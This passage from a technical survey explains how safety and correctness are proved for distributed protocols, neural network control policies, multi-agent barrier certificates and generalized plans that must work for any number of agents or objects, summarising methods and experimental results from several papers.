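IC3Syn searches only finite instances, so an invariant it finds remains a candidate for larger sizes until it is proved. Cao and colleagues used TLAPS, a proof checker for the specification language TLA+, to prove all 29 invariants inductive for every size. Language-model agents wrote most of these proofs. The longest, for a protocol that MongoDB uses to keep copies of a database consistent, has over 3,000 lines, none of them written by a person. *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (2025) concentrates on writing proofs, and takes its distributed-protocol benchmarks from existing proofs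 about inductive invariants. A model's mistakes in finding or proving invariants can waste time but cannot make an unsafe protocol pass, because the proof checker verifies every step.

### Predicate abstraction for neural policies

All these tools require each agent's rules as short formulas. A neural network can also be written as a formula, but every ReLU neuron adds a case distinction, and a proof about long runs may need many copies of the network. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) avoids the copies by examining one decision at a time.

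Their method groups states by a list of predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions such as "x is at least 7". All states that satisfy the same predicates form one abstract state. Abstract state A has a step to abstract state B if, in at least one real state in A, the policy chooses an action that can lead into B. The method starts from the abstract states that contain starting states and follows these steps. If it never reaches an abstract state that contains a bad state, the policy is safe, and the real states in all the abstract states it reached form an inductive invariant.

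For two vehicles, the single predicate "the gap is at least 1" is enough. It separates crashes from all other states, so it only remains to check whether the network can ever take a gap of at least 1 to one below 1. The predicate "the gap is at least 2" would not work because it groups a gap of 1 with a crash, so the method would report a danger even if the policy were perfect.

Each question about a step involves just one copy of the network, but a general SMT solver was still too slow. Vinzent and colleagues therefore let the integer variables take any real value and gave the question to Marabou, a solver designed for neural networks. If Marabou finds no solution among the real numbers, there is none among the integers. If it finds one with, say, x = 2.5, the method searches again separately with x ≤ 2 and with x ≥ 3.

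The tested networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. In Blocksworld, the policy must never put too many blocks on the table, and moves can fail at random. The method proved policies safe from every permitted starting state when its predicates described everything except the cost of moves. In a sliding-tile puzzle, it did so for 4,839 of 4,900 groups of starting states. Listing all reachable states exhausted the computer's memory on every task except a small racetrack. On the other tasks, unrolling the policy, with one copy of the network for each step, got no further than seven steps.

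But people had to choose the predicates. If they chose too few, each group covered so many inputs that the questions about the network took a lot of computation to answer, and if they chose too many, the number of groups became very large.

*Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automates the choice of predicates with a refinement loop. The loop starts with no predicates and computes the abstract states. If these contain a path to a bad state, it checks whether a real run can follow that path. If the environment's rules make this impossible, the loop adds predicates that capture the reason. If the environment allows the run but the policy chooses a different action at some point, the path exists only because the policy chooses the path's action in another concrete state within the same abstract state. The loop then adds predicates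 that separate the two concrete states, traces those predicates back along the path and starts again. Given enough time, the loop always ends with either a proof or a real unsafe run, because an instance has finitely many states.

Within 12 hours per case, this version proved 14 of 27 policies safe, found unsafe runs for six and left seven undecided. The general-purpose model checker nuXmv, which received the same networks as formulas, proved none of them safe. These are the times for the Blocksworld policies that ignore the cost of moves:

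| Blocks | 16 neurons per layer | 32 neurons per layer | 64 neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 seconds | 13 seconds | 82 seconds |
| 6 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes | 99 minutes |
| 8 | 8 hours | over 12 hours | over 12 hours |

Every entry in the table is for a separately trained policy and an instance of fixed size. The policies are ordinary feed-forward networks, so the policy for six blocks can't take an instance with seven as input. The predicates also refer to particular variables of one instance, and for the smallest networks the number of predicates rose from 19 with four blocks to 64 with eight.

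Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann named support for GNNs as a major next step. A GNN could take instances of any size as input, but predicates about specific blocks, such as block 3 or block 5, would still give a separate proof for each size. A single proof for all sizes would need predicates about every block and a way to check the network's decisions without fixing the number of blocks. That check was easy for the line of vehicles because the network takes one gap as input, however long the line is.

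## Barrier certificates for many learned controllers

Two evaluations of the network were enough for the line of vehicles because gaps were whole numbers and all vehicles moved in steps. Real vehicles can be any distance apart, and they move continuously, so there is no next step to check. The continuous counterpart of an inductive invariant is a barrier certificate, a function h of the state whose sign separates safe from unsafe states. Proving safety then requires checking how fast h can fall.

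### The barrier condition

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, give three requirements, which mirror those for an inductive invariant:

- In every starting state, h ≥ 0.
- In every unsafe state, h < 0.
- Wherever h ≥ 0, its rate of change is at least −α(h).

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(h) = ah for a positive constant a. The third requirement limits how fast h can fall. This limit shrinks as h approaches zero, and at zero h cannot fall.

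Suppose a vehicle approaches a stationary obstacle and must stay at least 1 meter away. Let g be the gap in meters and let h = g − 1. Driving at speed v shrinks the gap at rate v, so with a = 1 the condition becomes v ≤ g − 1. The vehicle may drive at up to 4 meters per second when the gap is 5 meters and up to 1 meter per second when it is 2 meters, and it must stand still when the gap is 1 meter. If it always drives at the limit, h halves about every 0.7 seconds and never reaches zero.

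The general proof multiplies h by e^(at). The product changes at the rate e^(at)(h′ + ah), where h′ is the rate of change of h. The condition makes this rate nonnegative, so the product never drops below its starting value, and

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−at) ≥ 0 for all t ≥ 0

This example assumes that the vehicle can change speed instantly. With real brakes, a vehicle traveling at 10 meters per second will crash if it is 1.5 meters from the obstacle, even though h = 0.5. If it can slow down by at most b meters per second each second, it needs v²/(2b) meters to stop, and a valid choice is h = g − 1 − v²/(2b). With b = 5 and a speed of 10, h is negative at any gap below 11 meters. Control limits therefore reduce the set of states that a certificate can cover. The reduced set has a formula for one vehicle on a straight road, but is hard to compute for a drone with twelve state variables.

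### One certificate per agent

A certificate for the joint state of 1,000 drones would have thousands of inputs and would work only for 1,000 drones. Qin and colleagues instead give each agent its own function hᵢ, which depends only on the agent's state and the states of the agents it can sense. hᵢ must be negative whenever another agent is closer than a set safe distance. They prove that if every agent starts with hᵢ ≥ 0 and every hᵢ satisfies the rate condition, no two agents ever come closer than that distance. The proof applies the single-vehicle argument to each agent separately, so it holds for any number of agents.

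Splitting the certificate works because collisions are local. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses the same fact to define a group as safe if and only if every agent's neighborhood is safe. This reasoning doesn't extend to properties that depend on a total. For example, if an aisle jams once 40% of the fleet is in it, and robots can't sense the whole fleet, no robot's neighborhood shows how close the aisle is to jamming.

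The rate condition depends on agents outside the neighborhood, though. An agent's hᵢ also changes when its neighbors move, and their moves depend on their own neighbors, which the first agent may not sense. Checking the condition means either including the neighbors' neighbors or allowing for every move a neighbor could make.

Qin and colleagues trained one network for the certificate and another for the policy. Both aggregate information about neighbors by taking the maximum, so they accept any number of neighbors. Training requires a model of the agents' dynamics and penalizes every sampled state that violates one of the three requirements. During operation, an optional correction adjusts an agent's action whenever the learned certificate's rate condition fails.

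They trained with 8 drones and tested with up to 1,024 in a maze and a tunnel. The safety rate is the share of time that a drone spends at a safe distance, averaged over all drones:

| Drones | Maze, with correction | Maze, without | Tunnel, with correction | Tunnel, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| 8 | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.98% | 99.92% |
| 32 | 99.87% | 98.69% | 99.88% | 98.66% |
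| 1,024 | 99.56% | 97.41% | 99.46% | 97.27% |

With 1,024 drones in the maze, a rate of 99.56% means that four or five drones are too close to another at any given moment, compared with about 27 without the correction. The theorem would rule this out if its conditions held, so the trained networks must violate them in some states. Qin and colleagues explain that satisfying the conditions on every training sample does not guarantee satisfying them in every state met during testing. They also derive a statistical bound on violations, but it applies only to runs drawn from the same distribution as the training runs.

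### When neighbors come and go

The value of an agent's certificate, hᵢ, can jump when another agent comes into sensing range. If it drops from 0.2 to −0.1 at that moment, the agent has crossed the boundary even if the rate condition holds at all other times. A proof based on rates of change must therefore rule out such jumps.

Graph control barrier functions (GCBFs) use a GNN as the certificate h, with an edge between an agent and everything it senses. *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023) introduced them with a theorem about a given set of N agents. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) extended the theorem to every N by requiring that h stay the same when a neighbor at the edge of the sensing range is removed or moves slightly. This makes h change smoothly as agents enter and leave the sensing range. If one function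 h meets these requirements and the rate condition, and if h ≥ 0 for every agent rules out collisions, then any number of agents that start with h ≥ 0 stay safe forever.

The theorem assumes that the agents' dynamics are known and, for simplicity, identical. The sensing range must be long enough for an agent to react to an obstacle, and the policy must satisfy the rate condition without exceeding the control limits. The number of neighbors must also be bounded, which holds because the agents' size limits how many can fit in a sensing circle without touching.

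With this bound, one check with a fixed number of inputs covers infinitely many population sizes, but that number is large. In the experiments, the sensing radius was ten times the radius of an agent's body, so about 90 agents fit into one sensing circle. If each agent has two position and two velocity coordinates, a full neighborhood has about 360 inputs, not counting the neighbors' neighbors.

The trained network also only approximately meets the requirements at the edge of the sensing range. It weights neighbors by attention, and Zhang, So and colleagues observed that the weights approach zero near the edge without being trained to do so. But the formula for these weights never gives exactly zero. Designers could make a network meet the requirements exactly by multiplying each neighbor's contribution by a function that falls smoothly to zero at the edge.

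To account for control limits, they labeled a training state as safe only if the current policy could run from it for a number of steps, usually 32, without a collision. The safety rate dropped when they used only 4 steps, which can be too few to detect an unavoidable collision.

Zhang, So and colleagues trained with 8 agents and tested with up to 1,024. Their safety rate is stricter than that of Qin and colleagues because it counts an agent as unsafe if it collides even once in a run. The reported rate was over 80% with more than 1,000 agents, which still allows about 200 of them to collide. In other tests, with 1,024 agents and 128 obstacles, over 98% reached their goals without a collision.

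Crowding probably explains much of this difference. In training, eight agents shared a 4 × 4 area, so an agent placed at random had 0.3 neighbors on average. In the tests that kept the area fixed, 1,024 agents shared an area as small as 8 × 8, with about 12 neighbors each. In the two-dimensional obstacle tests, the same number of agents shared a 32 × 32 area, with fewer than one neighbor each. A local certificate can work at any population size if the neighborhoods look like those in training, but the training neighborhoods were rarely crowded.

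The theorem also assumes continuous time, whereas simulators and digital controllers work in steps. Zhang, So and colleagues tested a handwritten controller that has a safety proof for agents with limited acceleration. Its safety rate was close to but below 100%, and they suspect that the time steps, which the proof ignores, caused the remaining collisions.

Six real drones exchanged positions in 32 trials without a collision. By the rule of three, this bounds the failure rate under those conditions at about 9%.

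Safety did not ensure that every agent reached its goal. The share of agents that arrived fell as the area became more crowded, because the controller that steers them there cannot resolve deadlocks.

### Reusing a certificate in a longer platoon

*Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* (Zhang, Xiu and colleagues, 2023) extends proofs from small systems to large ones when the connections between agents are fixed. Its main example is a platoon, a line of trucks that should spread out evenly. Each truck measures its distance to the trucks ahead and behind.

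Each truck has a function Vᵢ that is zero when its two gaps are equal and positive otherwise. In control theory, a Lyapunov function must keep falling until the system reaches its goal. Here, Vᵢ has to fall only while it is at least a fixed fraction of each neighbor's value.

If the fraction is 0.8 and three neighboring trucks have values 10, 6 and 4, the first truck must reduce its value because 10 is more than 0.8 × 6. The second and third may let their values rise for now, because 6 is less than 0.8 × 10 and 4 is less than 0.8 × 6. The truck with the largest value in the platoon must always reduce it, so the largest value keeps falling toward zero, and the other values, which cannot exceed it, also approach zero. This argument holds for any number of trucks.

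A certificate for five trucks therefore covers every longer platoon, provided that the three middle trucks share a controller and a function. In the longer platoon, the first and last trucks use the controllers and functions of the first and last of the five, and all the others use those of the middle trucks. Every truck then has the same kinds of neighbors as its counterpart among the five, so its condition already holds. The number five works like a cutoff, except that longer platoons may still be stable if nobody finds a certificate for five trucks.

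The proof requires known dynamics and a close match between the small system and the large one. It shows stability but not safety. For example, a truck that touches both neighbors has two equal gaps of zero, so its Vᵢ is zero, the same as for a perfectly placed truck.

Zhang, Xiu and colleagues trained controllers on 5 trucks or 4 drones and tested them on 100 of each. They measured tracking error, the distance from the desired formation, rather than collisions. Tracking error was up to 75% lower than with standard reinforcement learning. They call the trained functions only candidates because they checked the conditions on finitely many samples.

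### Searching for counterexamples

The theorems for any number of agents apply to a trained network only if their conditions hold in every state, including states that were not sampled. Neither Qin and colleagues nor GCBF+ checks this for the trained networks, and GCBF+ calls such a check "difficult, if not impossible".

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a method that combines training with a complete check. A neural proof consists of a proof rule, such as the three barrier requirements, and a neural network that satisfies it. A learner trains the network on sampled states. An SMT solver then searches the entire state space for a state that violates the rule. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the training data and retrains the network. If the solver proves that there is none, the certificate is valid everywhere, no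 matter how few samples the learner used.

The example of the vehicle and stationary obstacle shows what the solver adds to sampling. Suppose the learner samples gaps of 1, 2 and 3 meters, where the condition v ≤ g − 1 allows speeds of up to 0, 1 and 2 meters per second. The trained policy sets the speed to 0 at a gap of 1 meter, increases it linearly with the gap to 1 meter per second at 1.5 meters, and keeps it there for all larger gaps. The policy satisfies the condition at all three samples but violates it at every gap between 1 and 2 meters. At 1.5 meters, for example, the vehicle drives at 1 meter per second when the limit is 0.5.

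This policy is still safe. With a = 2 instead of a = 1, the limit becomes 2(g − 1), and the policy never exceeds it. A counterexample shows that a policy and a certificate are incompatible, and changing the certificate may fix this.

The solver needs a complete model of the dynamics, and the search takes more computation as networks grow. Abate calls the need for scalable solutions "acute" and mentions an alternative that drops the solver and gives a statistical guarantee instead. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) keeps the guarantee for every state but replaces the SMT solver with a method that encloses the network and its rate of change between linear bounds, then checks the barrier condition on those bounds. This method is faster and works for larger networks, but it can reject a valid certificate if the bounds are too loose.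 The neural-network verifier alpha-beta-CROWN also uses linear bounds, and the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) covers its use in control.

*Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) applies the counterexample loop to groups of agents. Each agent has a Lyapunov network for reaching its goal and a barrier network for avoiding collisions. A neural-network verifier checks one agent's conditions at a time, which is easier than checking the whole group at once.

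The verifier uses discrete time steps and a learned model of the dynamics. Zhou and colleagues require the conditions to hold with a margin that covers the errors from both, so that the result is valid for the real system. But they estimate the model's error as the largest error found on a grid of test points, so the proof depends on the error being no larger between those points.

Zhou and colleagues ran simulations with either four robots or a platoon of four vehicles. They write that their certificates can be transferred to larger systems without a new check, but their theorem requires a map that assigns each agent in the new system to a different agent in the verified one, so the new system can't have more agents than the verified one. The platoon lemma of Zhang, Xiu and colleagues avoids this limit by matching each truck's neighborhood separately, so a thousand trucks can correspond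 to the same middle truck.

### Verifying collision avoidance pair by pair

*Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) presents ReBAR, a method that checks trained policies without a learned certificate. ReBAR works backward from a collision. For two agents, it computes a region containing every relative position from which the policies could cause a collision in the next step. If this region lies inside the collision zone, only agents that are already colliding can collide in the next step. "Not colliding" is then an inductive invariant, so agents that start apart never collide.

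ReBAR computes the region by solving mixed-integer linear programs, which requires linear dynamics and piecewise-linear networks, such as ReLU networks. It allows for errors in the agents' position measurements. For n agents, the method repeats the check for every pair while letting the positions of all other agents vary. If every pair passes, the whole group is safe for runs of any length.

In one example, ReBAR proved that an agent with a trained policy never hits a stationary agent. A harder test used two moving agents whose networks had learned from a million examples to imitate an established collision-avoidance rule. Their average training error was very small, but ReBAR could not verify them as safe everywhere. In 11 seconds, it found a region of relative positions from which they could collide. Such a region is still useful during operation, because a check that takes about 1.4 milliseconds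 can show that no collision is possible in the next step.

The largest test had ten agents, which form 45 pairs. Checking each pair took three to six minutes, so the whole check takes minutes on enough parallel computers or up to about four hours on one. Dong and colleagues did not train these agents to avoid each other, so the test shows how the running time scales but does not show that a team of ten is safe.

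Each team size also needs its own networks and proof, because every policy takes the states of all agents as input. If all agents instead shared one network that read only a fixed number of nearest neighbors, a single pair check that allowed for every possible placement of those neighbors would cover every team size. Dong and colleagues name policies with local observations as future work.

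## Generalized planning: proving that one plan solves every instance

Most of the proofs so far let the number of agents grow, but planning usually involves a single agent and a growing number of objects. Generalized planning is the search for one plan that reaches the goal in every instance of a family. Some of these plans have short proofs of correctness.

### Domains, instances and a first proof

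*Learning General Policies From Examples* (Bonet and Geffner, 2025) defines a planning domain by its object types, predicates and action schemas, plus any constants that all instances share. A predicate is a property or relation that may be true of some objects, such as "block x is on block y". An action schema describes an action with placeholders for the objects. For example, in a version of Blocksworld with a robot gripper, the schema unstack(x, y) requires that x is on y, nothing is on x and the gripper is empty. Afterward the gripper holds x.

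The action unstack(x, y) can be filled in 90 ways with ten blocks and 9,900 ways with 100. A plan that works for every instance therefore can't name particular blocks. It can instead refer to features, which are numbers or yes-or-no facts that have a value in every state of every instance.

Suppose the goal is to clear a target block and end with an empty gripper. Let n be the number of blocks above the target, and let H be 1 if the gripper holds a block and 0 if it doesn't. Two rules are enough:

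- If the gripper is empty and n > 0, pick up a block from above the target. This lowers n and sets H to 1.
- If the gripper holds a block, put it down somewhere that isn't above the target. This sets H to 0 and leaves n unchanged.

*Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision* (Francès, Bonet and Geffner, 2021) proves that a slightly longer version of this plan is correct for towers of any height. The proof has two parts. First, the robot always has a next step until it reaches the goal. If it is holding a block, it can put the block on the table. If the gripper is empty and n > 0, the top block of the tower has nothing on it, so the robot can pick it up.

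Second, the pair (n, H) gets smaller at every step, if we compare n first and use H only to break ties. Picking up a block lowers n, and putting it down lowers H while n stays the same. With three blocks above the target, the pairs are

(3, 0), (2, 1), (2, 0), (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0)

Pairs of whole numbers can't decrease forever in this order, so the plan must stop, and it can stop only at the goal. Neither part of the proof depends on the height of the tower or the number of other blocks.

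The proof would fail if the second rule let the robot put the block down anywhere. Bonet and Geffner point out that the robot could then keep picking up the same block and putting it back on the tower forever. Each time it put the block back, the pair would go from (2, 1) back up to (3, 0).

### One-dimensional problems

In 2010, Yuxiao Hu and Hector Levesque described a class of problems in which tests on small instances prove a plan for all instances. They called these problems one-dimensional. A simplified version by Hu and De Giacomo, in *Generalized Planning* (2011), describes each state by a count of items left to process and m yes-or-no facts. It has four conditions:

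- Instances differ only in their starting count.
- Each action either leaves the count alone or lowers it by one, and its effect is the same for every count above zero.
- The agent cannot tell one count above zero from another.
- The goal requires a count of zero.

For example, a robot might have to shelve an unknown number of parcels one at a time. The count is the number of unshelved parcels, and the only other fact is whether the robot is holding one.

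The plan may have memory in the form of l internal states. If there are m facts and the plan works for every starting count from 0 to l·2ᵐ + 1, it works for every starting count. A plan for the parcels needs only one internal state: pick up a parcel, shelve it, and repeat until none is left. With l = 1 and m = 1 the bound is 3, so four tests, with 0 to 3 parcels, prove that the plan works for any number of parcels. With ten internal states and three facts, the tests would have to cover every starting count up to 81.

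This works because the plan's internal state and the m facts have only l·2ᵐ possible combinations. While items remain, the combination at one drop in the count determines the combination at the next, because neither the agent's observations nor the effects of its actions depend on how many items are left. All instances therefore go through the same sequence of combinations, and an instance with i items leaves it after i drops. Some combination must repeat within l·2ᵐ drops, and the sequence cycles from then on. When a larger instance runs out of items, it is in the same combination as some tested instance was, so it finishes the same way.

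The bound is a cutoff for plans with l internal states in problems with m facts. It has to grow with l because a plan with enough internal states can count. For example, a plan with a hundred internal states could shelve 50 parcels correctly and then stop, even if more remain.

Hu and De Giacomo also studied how to decide whether a generalized plan exists. They proved that a one-dimensional problem has one exactly when a single plan solves all the instances with starting counts from 0 to 2ᵐ. That plan may fail on larger instances, but they show how to repair it. In the instance that starts at 2ᵐ, the count takes 2ᵐ + 1 different values while the facts have only 2ᵐ combinations, so the same combination must occur at two different counts. They redirect the plan from the later of these two points back to the earlier one, creating a loop. On larger instances, the plan repeats the loop until few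 enough items are left, then finishes as it would on a small instance.

The problem can therefore be decided using memory that grows at most exponentially with the size of the input (EXPSPACE). Deciding whether one plan solves every instance in a finite set is no easier in general, since it is EXPSPACE-complete when the instances are described compactly, for example by predicates instead of a list of states.

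Many planning problems don't meet the four conditions. Clearing a block meets them only if the robot can't put blocks back on the tower, because the conditions don't allow the count to rise. Stacking block x on block y when both have blocks above them requires two counts.

### Replacing objects with counters

Qualitative numeric planning, which Siddharth Srivastava and colleagues introduced in 2011, allows several counters that can rise and fall. Actions change a counter by an unknown amount, and a plan can test only whether the counter is zero or positive. A problem with three counters and one yes-or-no fact therefore has 16 combinations, however many objects there are. Srivastava and colleagues proved that these problems are decidable.

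For clearing a block, the abstract problem keeps only n and H:

| Abstract action | Requires | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pick from above | empty gripper, n > 0 | gripper holds a block, n falls |
| Put aside | gripper holds a block | gripper is empty |

A plan that alternates between these actions must eventually end, even though it can return to "n is positive, gripper is empty" many times. This is because n falls on every pass and never rises, and the model excludes counters that keep falling without reaching zero.

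This proves that the plan solves the abstract problem. For the result to apply to real towers, the abstraction must be sound, meaning roughly that the abstract actions correctly describe what the real ones do in every instance. Bonet and Geffner showed in 2018 that any solution of a sound abstraction also solves the original problem.

In 2023, Cui, Kuang and Liu, in *Automatic Verification for Soundness of Bounded QNP Abstractions for Generalized Planning*, presented a tool that checks soundness. The user defines each counter as the number of objects with some property, and each abstract action as a short program of real actions. The tool then tries to prove four things:

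- Every real starting state satisfies the abstract starting conditions.
- An abstract action is available exactly when its program can run.
- The program changes every counter and fact in the way the abstract action describes.
- Whenever the abstract goal holds, so does the real one.

Cui and colleagues allow counters to change only by exactly one, so the third check doesn't require counting an unknown number of objects. "n falls by one" then means that exactly one block that was above the target before the step is not above it afterward, and that no block is newly above it. An SMT solver can check this without knowing how many blocks there are.

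The word "above" causes a different difficulty. One block is above another if a chain of "on" relations of any length connects them, which first-order logic cannot fully define. The tool gives the solver only some of the properties of such chains, so the solver may fail to prove that an abstraction is sound even when it is. The tool therefore returns either "true" or "unknown".

It proved all seven test abstractions sound:

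| Problem | Task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ClearA | clear a block | 4.2 s |
| OnAB | put one block on another from a different tower | 10.2 s |
| Gripper | carry balls from one room to another | 7.0 s |
| Logistics | deliver goods by vehicle | 6.0 s |
| GetLast | go through a linked list to its end | 3.5 s |
| FindA | find an element in a linked list | 3.5 s |
| Corner | reach one corner of a rectangular grid | 3.6 s |

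These times don't include finding the abstractions, which the tool takes as input. The user also supplies constraints meant to hold in every reachable state, such as "a gripper carries at most one ball". They serve the same purpose as auxiliary invariants for protocols. The tool assumes they hold, so a false constraint could let an unsound abstraction pass. The invariant methods described earlier could check them separately. The tool also requires abstract actions to be deterministic and their programs to be free of loops.

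### Closed, safe and acyclic

Bonet and Geffner give a general criterion for when a policy solves a family of instances. Their policies may allow several steps in the same state, so every run that follows the policy has to succeed. A dead end is a reachable state from which no sequence of actions leads to the goal. The criterion uses three properties:

- A policy is closed if it allows at least one step in every state it reaches that is neither a goal nor a dead end.
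- It is safe if it never reaches a dead end.
- It is acyclic if it has no infinite run.

A policy solves every instance in a family if and only if it is acyclic, safe and closed on that family. If it is acyclic, every run ends. Safety means that a run can't end in a dead end, and closedness means that it can't end in a non-goal state from which the goal is still reachable, so every run ends in a goal state. Conversely, a policy that isn't closed has a run that gets stuck, one that isn't safe has a run that enters a dead end, and one that isn't acyclic has a run that never finishes.

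"Safe" here means that the policy never reaches a dead end, which is a safety property in the usual sense. In the Spanner domain, an agent walks down a one-way corridor, collects spanners and uses them to tighten nuts at the end. Each spanner works only once, so leaving a needed one behind creates a dead end. The policy that Francès and colleagues learned avoids this in corridors of any length because the agent moves on only when there is nothing left to pick up or tighten.

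One can prove that a policy is acyclic by finding a measure that decreases at every step, like the pair (n, H). Francès and colleagues do this for Gripper, where a robot with two arms moves balls from room A to room B. Their program learned a policy from a single instance with four balls. Under this policy, the robot carries one ball at a time, although it could carry two.

The measure consists of four numbers: the balls lying in room A, the balls the robot holds while in A, the balls it holds while in B, and its location (0 for A and 1 for B). We compare them from left to right. With three balls, the first round trip looks like this:

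| Situation | Step | Measure before | Measure after |
|---|---|---|---|
| in A, holding nothing | pick up a ball | (3, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 0, 0) |
| in A, holding a ball | go to B | (2, 1, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 1, 1) |
| in B, holding a ball | drop it | (2, 0, 1, 1) | (2, 0, 0, 1) |
| in B, holding nothing | go to A | (2, 0, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |

At each step, the first number that changes goes down. The third and fourth numbers rise when the robot carries a ball to B, but this doesn't matter because the second has fallen. The same holds for any number of balls, so the policy is acyclic. It is also closed, because one of the four steps is always possible until every ball is in B, and safe, because Gripper has no dead ends. It therefore solves every instance.

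Francès and colleagues wrote proofs by hand for the policies they learned in nine domains. (The proof checker Lean can verify proofs about plans by computer, as the next section describes.)

### Proving termination from the rules alone

A suitable measure, like an inductive invariant, can be hard to find. Bonet and Geffner's learning method uses a test that needs no measure. The test depends only on which features each rule raises or lowers and which features must be zero or positive for the rule to apply. For Gripper, the method learned a policy with three features: the number of balls in room A, the number of balls the robot holds, and whether the robot is in room A.

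No rule raises the number of balls in A, so this number can change only finitely many times. After its last change, only the rule for dropping a ball can still affect the number of balls held, so that number can only fall and must also stop changing. From then on, the robot can move only to B if it holds a ball and only to A if it doesn't, so it changes rooms at most once more. Since every rule changes at least one feature, the run must end. The argument works for any number of balls because it relies only on whether each feature is zero or positive and on all features being whole numbers bounded above and below in each instance. The test runs in time polynomial in the number of rules and features.

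The method chooses features so that every policy it learns passes the test, so all its policies are acyclic at every size. It checks closedness and safety only on training instances. Bonet and Geffner found policies for 20 of 34 domains and tested 14 of them on much larger instances. Ten solved every instance unaided. The policies for full Blocksworld and for two versions of a sliding-tile puzzle sometimes reached states where no possible step matched any rule, and needed a short search to continue. These policies had been closed on all training instances. For Blocksworld, the training instances had 10 blocks and the test instances had 20 to 45. A fourth policy, for Childsnack, solved only 41.7% of its test instances even with the search.

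In 11 of the 14 domains where the method found no policy, the available features could not express a distinction the policy needed. Bonet and Geffner note that the features can capture only properties definable in first-order logic with two variables and counting, and that the same limit applies to GNNs.

### When actions can fail

In many domains, an action can have several possible outcomes. *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (Hofmann and Geffner, 2024) extends the proof method to these domains. A policy solves an instance if it never reaches a dead end, always has an action available before the goal, and chooses only actions with at least one outcome that lowers the measure. Other outcomes may raise it. The method assumes fairness, meaning that if the agent takes the same action in the same state infinitely often, every possible outcome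 occurs infinitely often.

In their Acrobatics domain, an acrobat has to reach the far end of a beam whose only ladder is at the start. Walking along the beam can end in a fall to the ground. Jumping over a segment is faster, but a fall from a jump can break the acrobat's leg, which is a dead end. The learned policy has two rules and one constraint:

- On the beam, move closer to the end.
- On the ground, climb the ladder or walk back toward it.
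- Never take an action that could leave the acrobat on the ground with a broken leg.

The constraint rules out jumping. For a beam of length L, a suitable measure is the acrobat's distance to the end while on the beam, and L + 1 plus the distance to the ladder while on the ground. This measure decreases when the acrobat walks toward the ladder, climbs it (from L + 1 to L), or steps successfully along the beam. A fall increases it, but the method allows this because the same action could have succeeded.

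The proof covers beams of any length but doesn't limit how long the acrobat takes to cross. If each step along the beam has a 10% chance of a fall, the chance of crossing 100 segments without falling is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000. The acrobat will almost surely reach the end eventually, but may need tens of thousands of attempts.

Hofmann and Geffner show that solving such a family largely reduces to ordinary generalized planning. Their planner treats the outcome of each action as the agent's choice. If a different outcome occurs, the agent is in another starting state, which a generalized policy already handles. This fails if the new state is a dead end, so the policy must avoid every action that could lead to one.

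Hofmann and Geffner tested their method on 12 domains, training on the smallest instances. The learned policy solved all test instances in seven domains, and a variant that describes forbidden steps instead of forbidden states did so in nine. For example, a policy for moving through a row of rooms was learned from instances with at most seven objects and solved instances with up to 33. Each test consisted of ten random runs, which could miss a rare failure. For four domains, including Acrobatics and a version of Blocksworld, they also proved by hand that the policy solves every solvable instance.

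### Plans written as programs

A generalized plan can also be a program with loops. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Verification of Linear Integer Planning Programs via Forgetting in LIAUPF*, verify such programs without asking anyone for an invariant or a measure. In one of their examples, block x is in one tower and block y in another, with nx blocks above x and ny blocks above y. The goal is to put x on y:

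- While ny ≠ 0, remove the top block from y's tower.
- While nx ≠ 0, remove the top block from x's tower.
- Put x on y.

The verification method translates the program into formulas that relate the value of each variable before and after every step. A loop may run any number of times, so the formulas describe each variable as a function of the number of passes completed. The program is correct if the formulas imply that it stops, that every action is possible when the program reaches it, and that the goal holds at the end. No algorithm can decide correctness for all programs.

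Fang and colleagues therefore identify a class of programs for which it is decidable. These programs have no "if" statements, no nested loops and no actions whose effects depend on the state. Each loop runs until some expression reaches zero, and each pass must change that expression by exactly one. Other numbers may change by a fixed amount per pass, and each pass must end with the same yes-or-no facts it started with.

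These restrictions let us calculate the number of passes in advance. If the expression starts at e and falls by one each time, the loop makes e passes, or never ends if e is negative. A number v that changes by d per pass ends at v + d·e, so a single arithmetic step can replace the loop. In the example, the first loop takes ny to ny − ny = 0, and the second does the same for nx. The last action is then possible, so the program works for every nx ≥ 0 and ny ≥ 0 as long as x isn't already on y. If a pass lowered the expression by two, an odd starting value would skip zero (5, 3, 1, −1, …) and the loop would never stop.

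The remaining formulas belong to linear integer arithmetic, which has addition and comparison but no multiplication of two variables. Algorithms can decide whether any statement in this language is true. But these formulas describe only the block counts, so a complete proof must also show that the abstraction from blocks to counts is sound. If x and y were in the same tower, for example, removing a block from above one could also change the count for the other, and the formulas would be wrong. Cui and colleagues' tool can check soundness for problems like this one.

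In the experiments, a separate program generated plans for each of 47 problems, using two to five sample starting states per plan. For 31 problems, at least one of these plans was in the decidable class. Each check took less than a second, even for a program of length 541. For 29 of the 31 problems, the plan generated from five starting states was correct for all starting states.

The checks also found plans that worked only on the samples. In a problem called Hall-A, the plans generated from two, three and four starting states always finished but did not always reach the goal, while the plan generated from five always reached it. In Childsnack, all four plans would reach the goal if they finished, but from some starting states they either never finished or called for an impossible action.

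The other 16 problems fell outside the class, mostly because their plans needed nested loops, "if" statements or actions with conditional effects. Gripper was one of them, even though its four-rule policy has a short hand-written proof.

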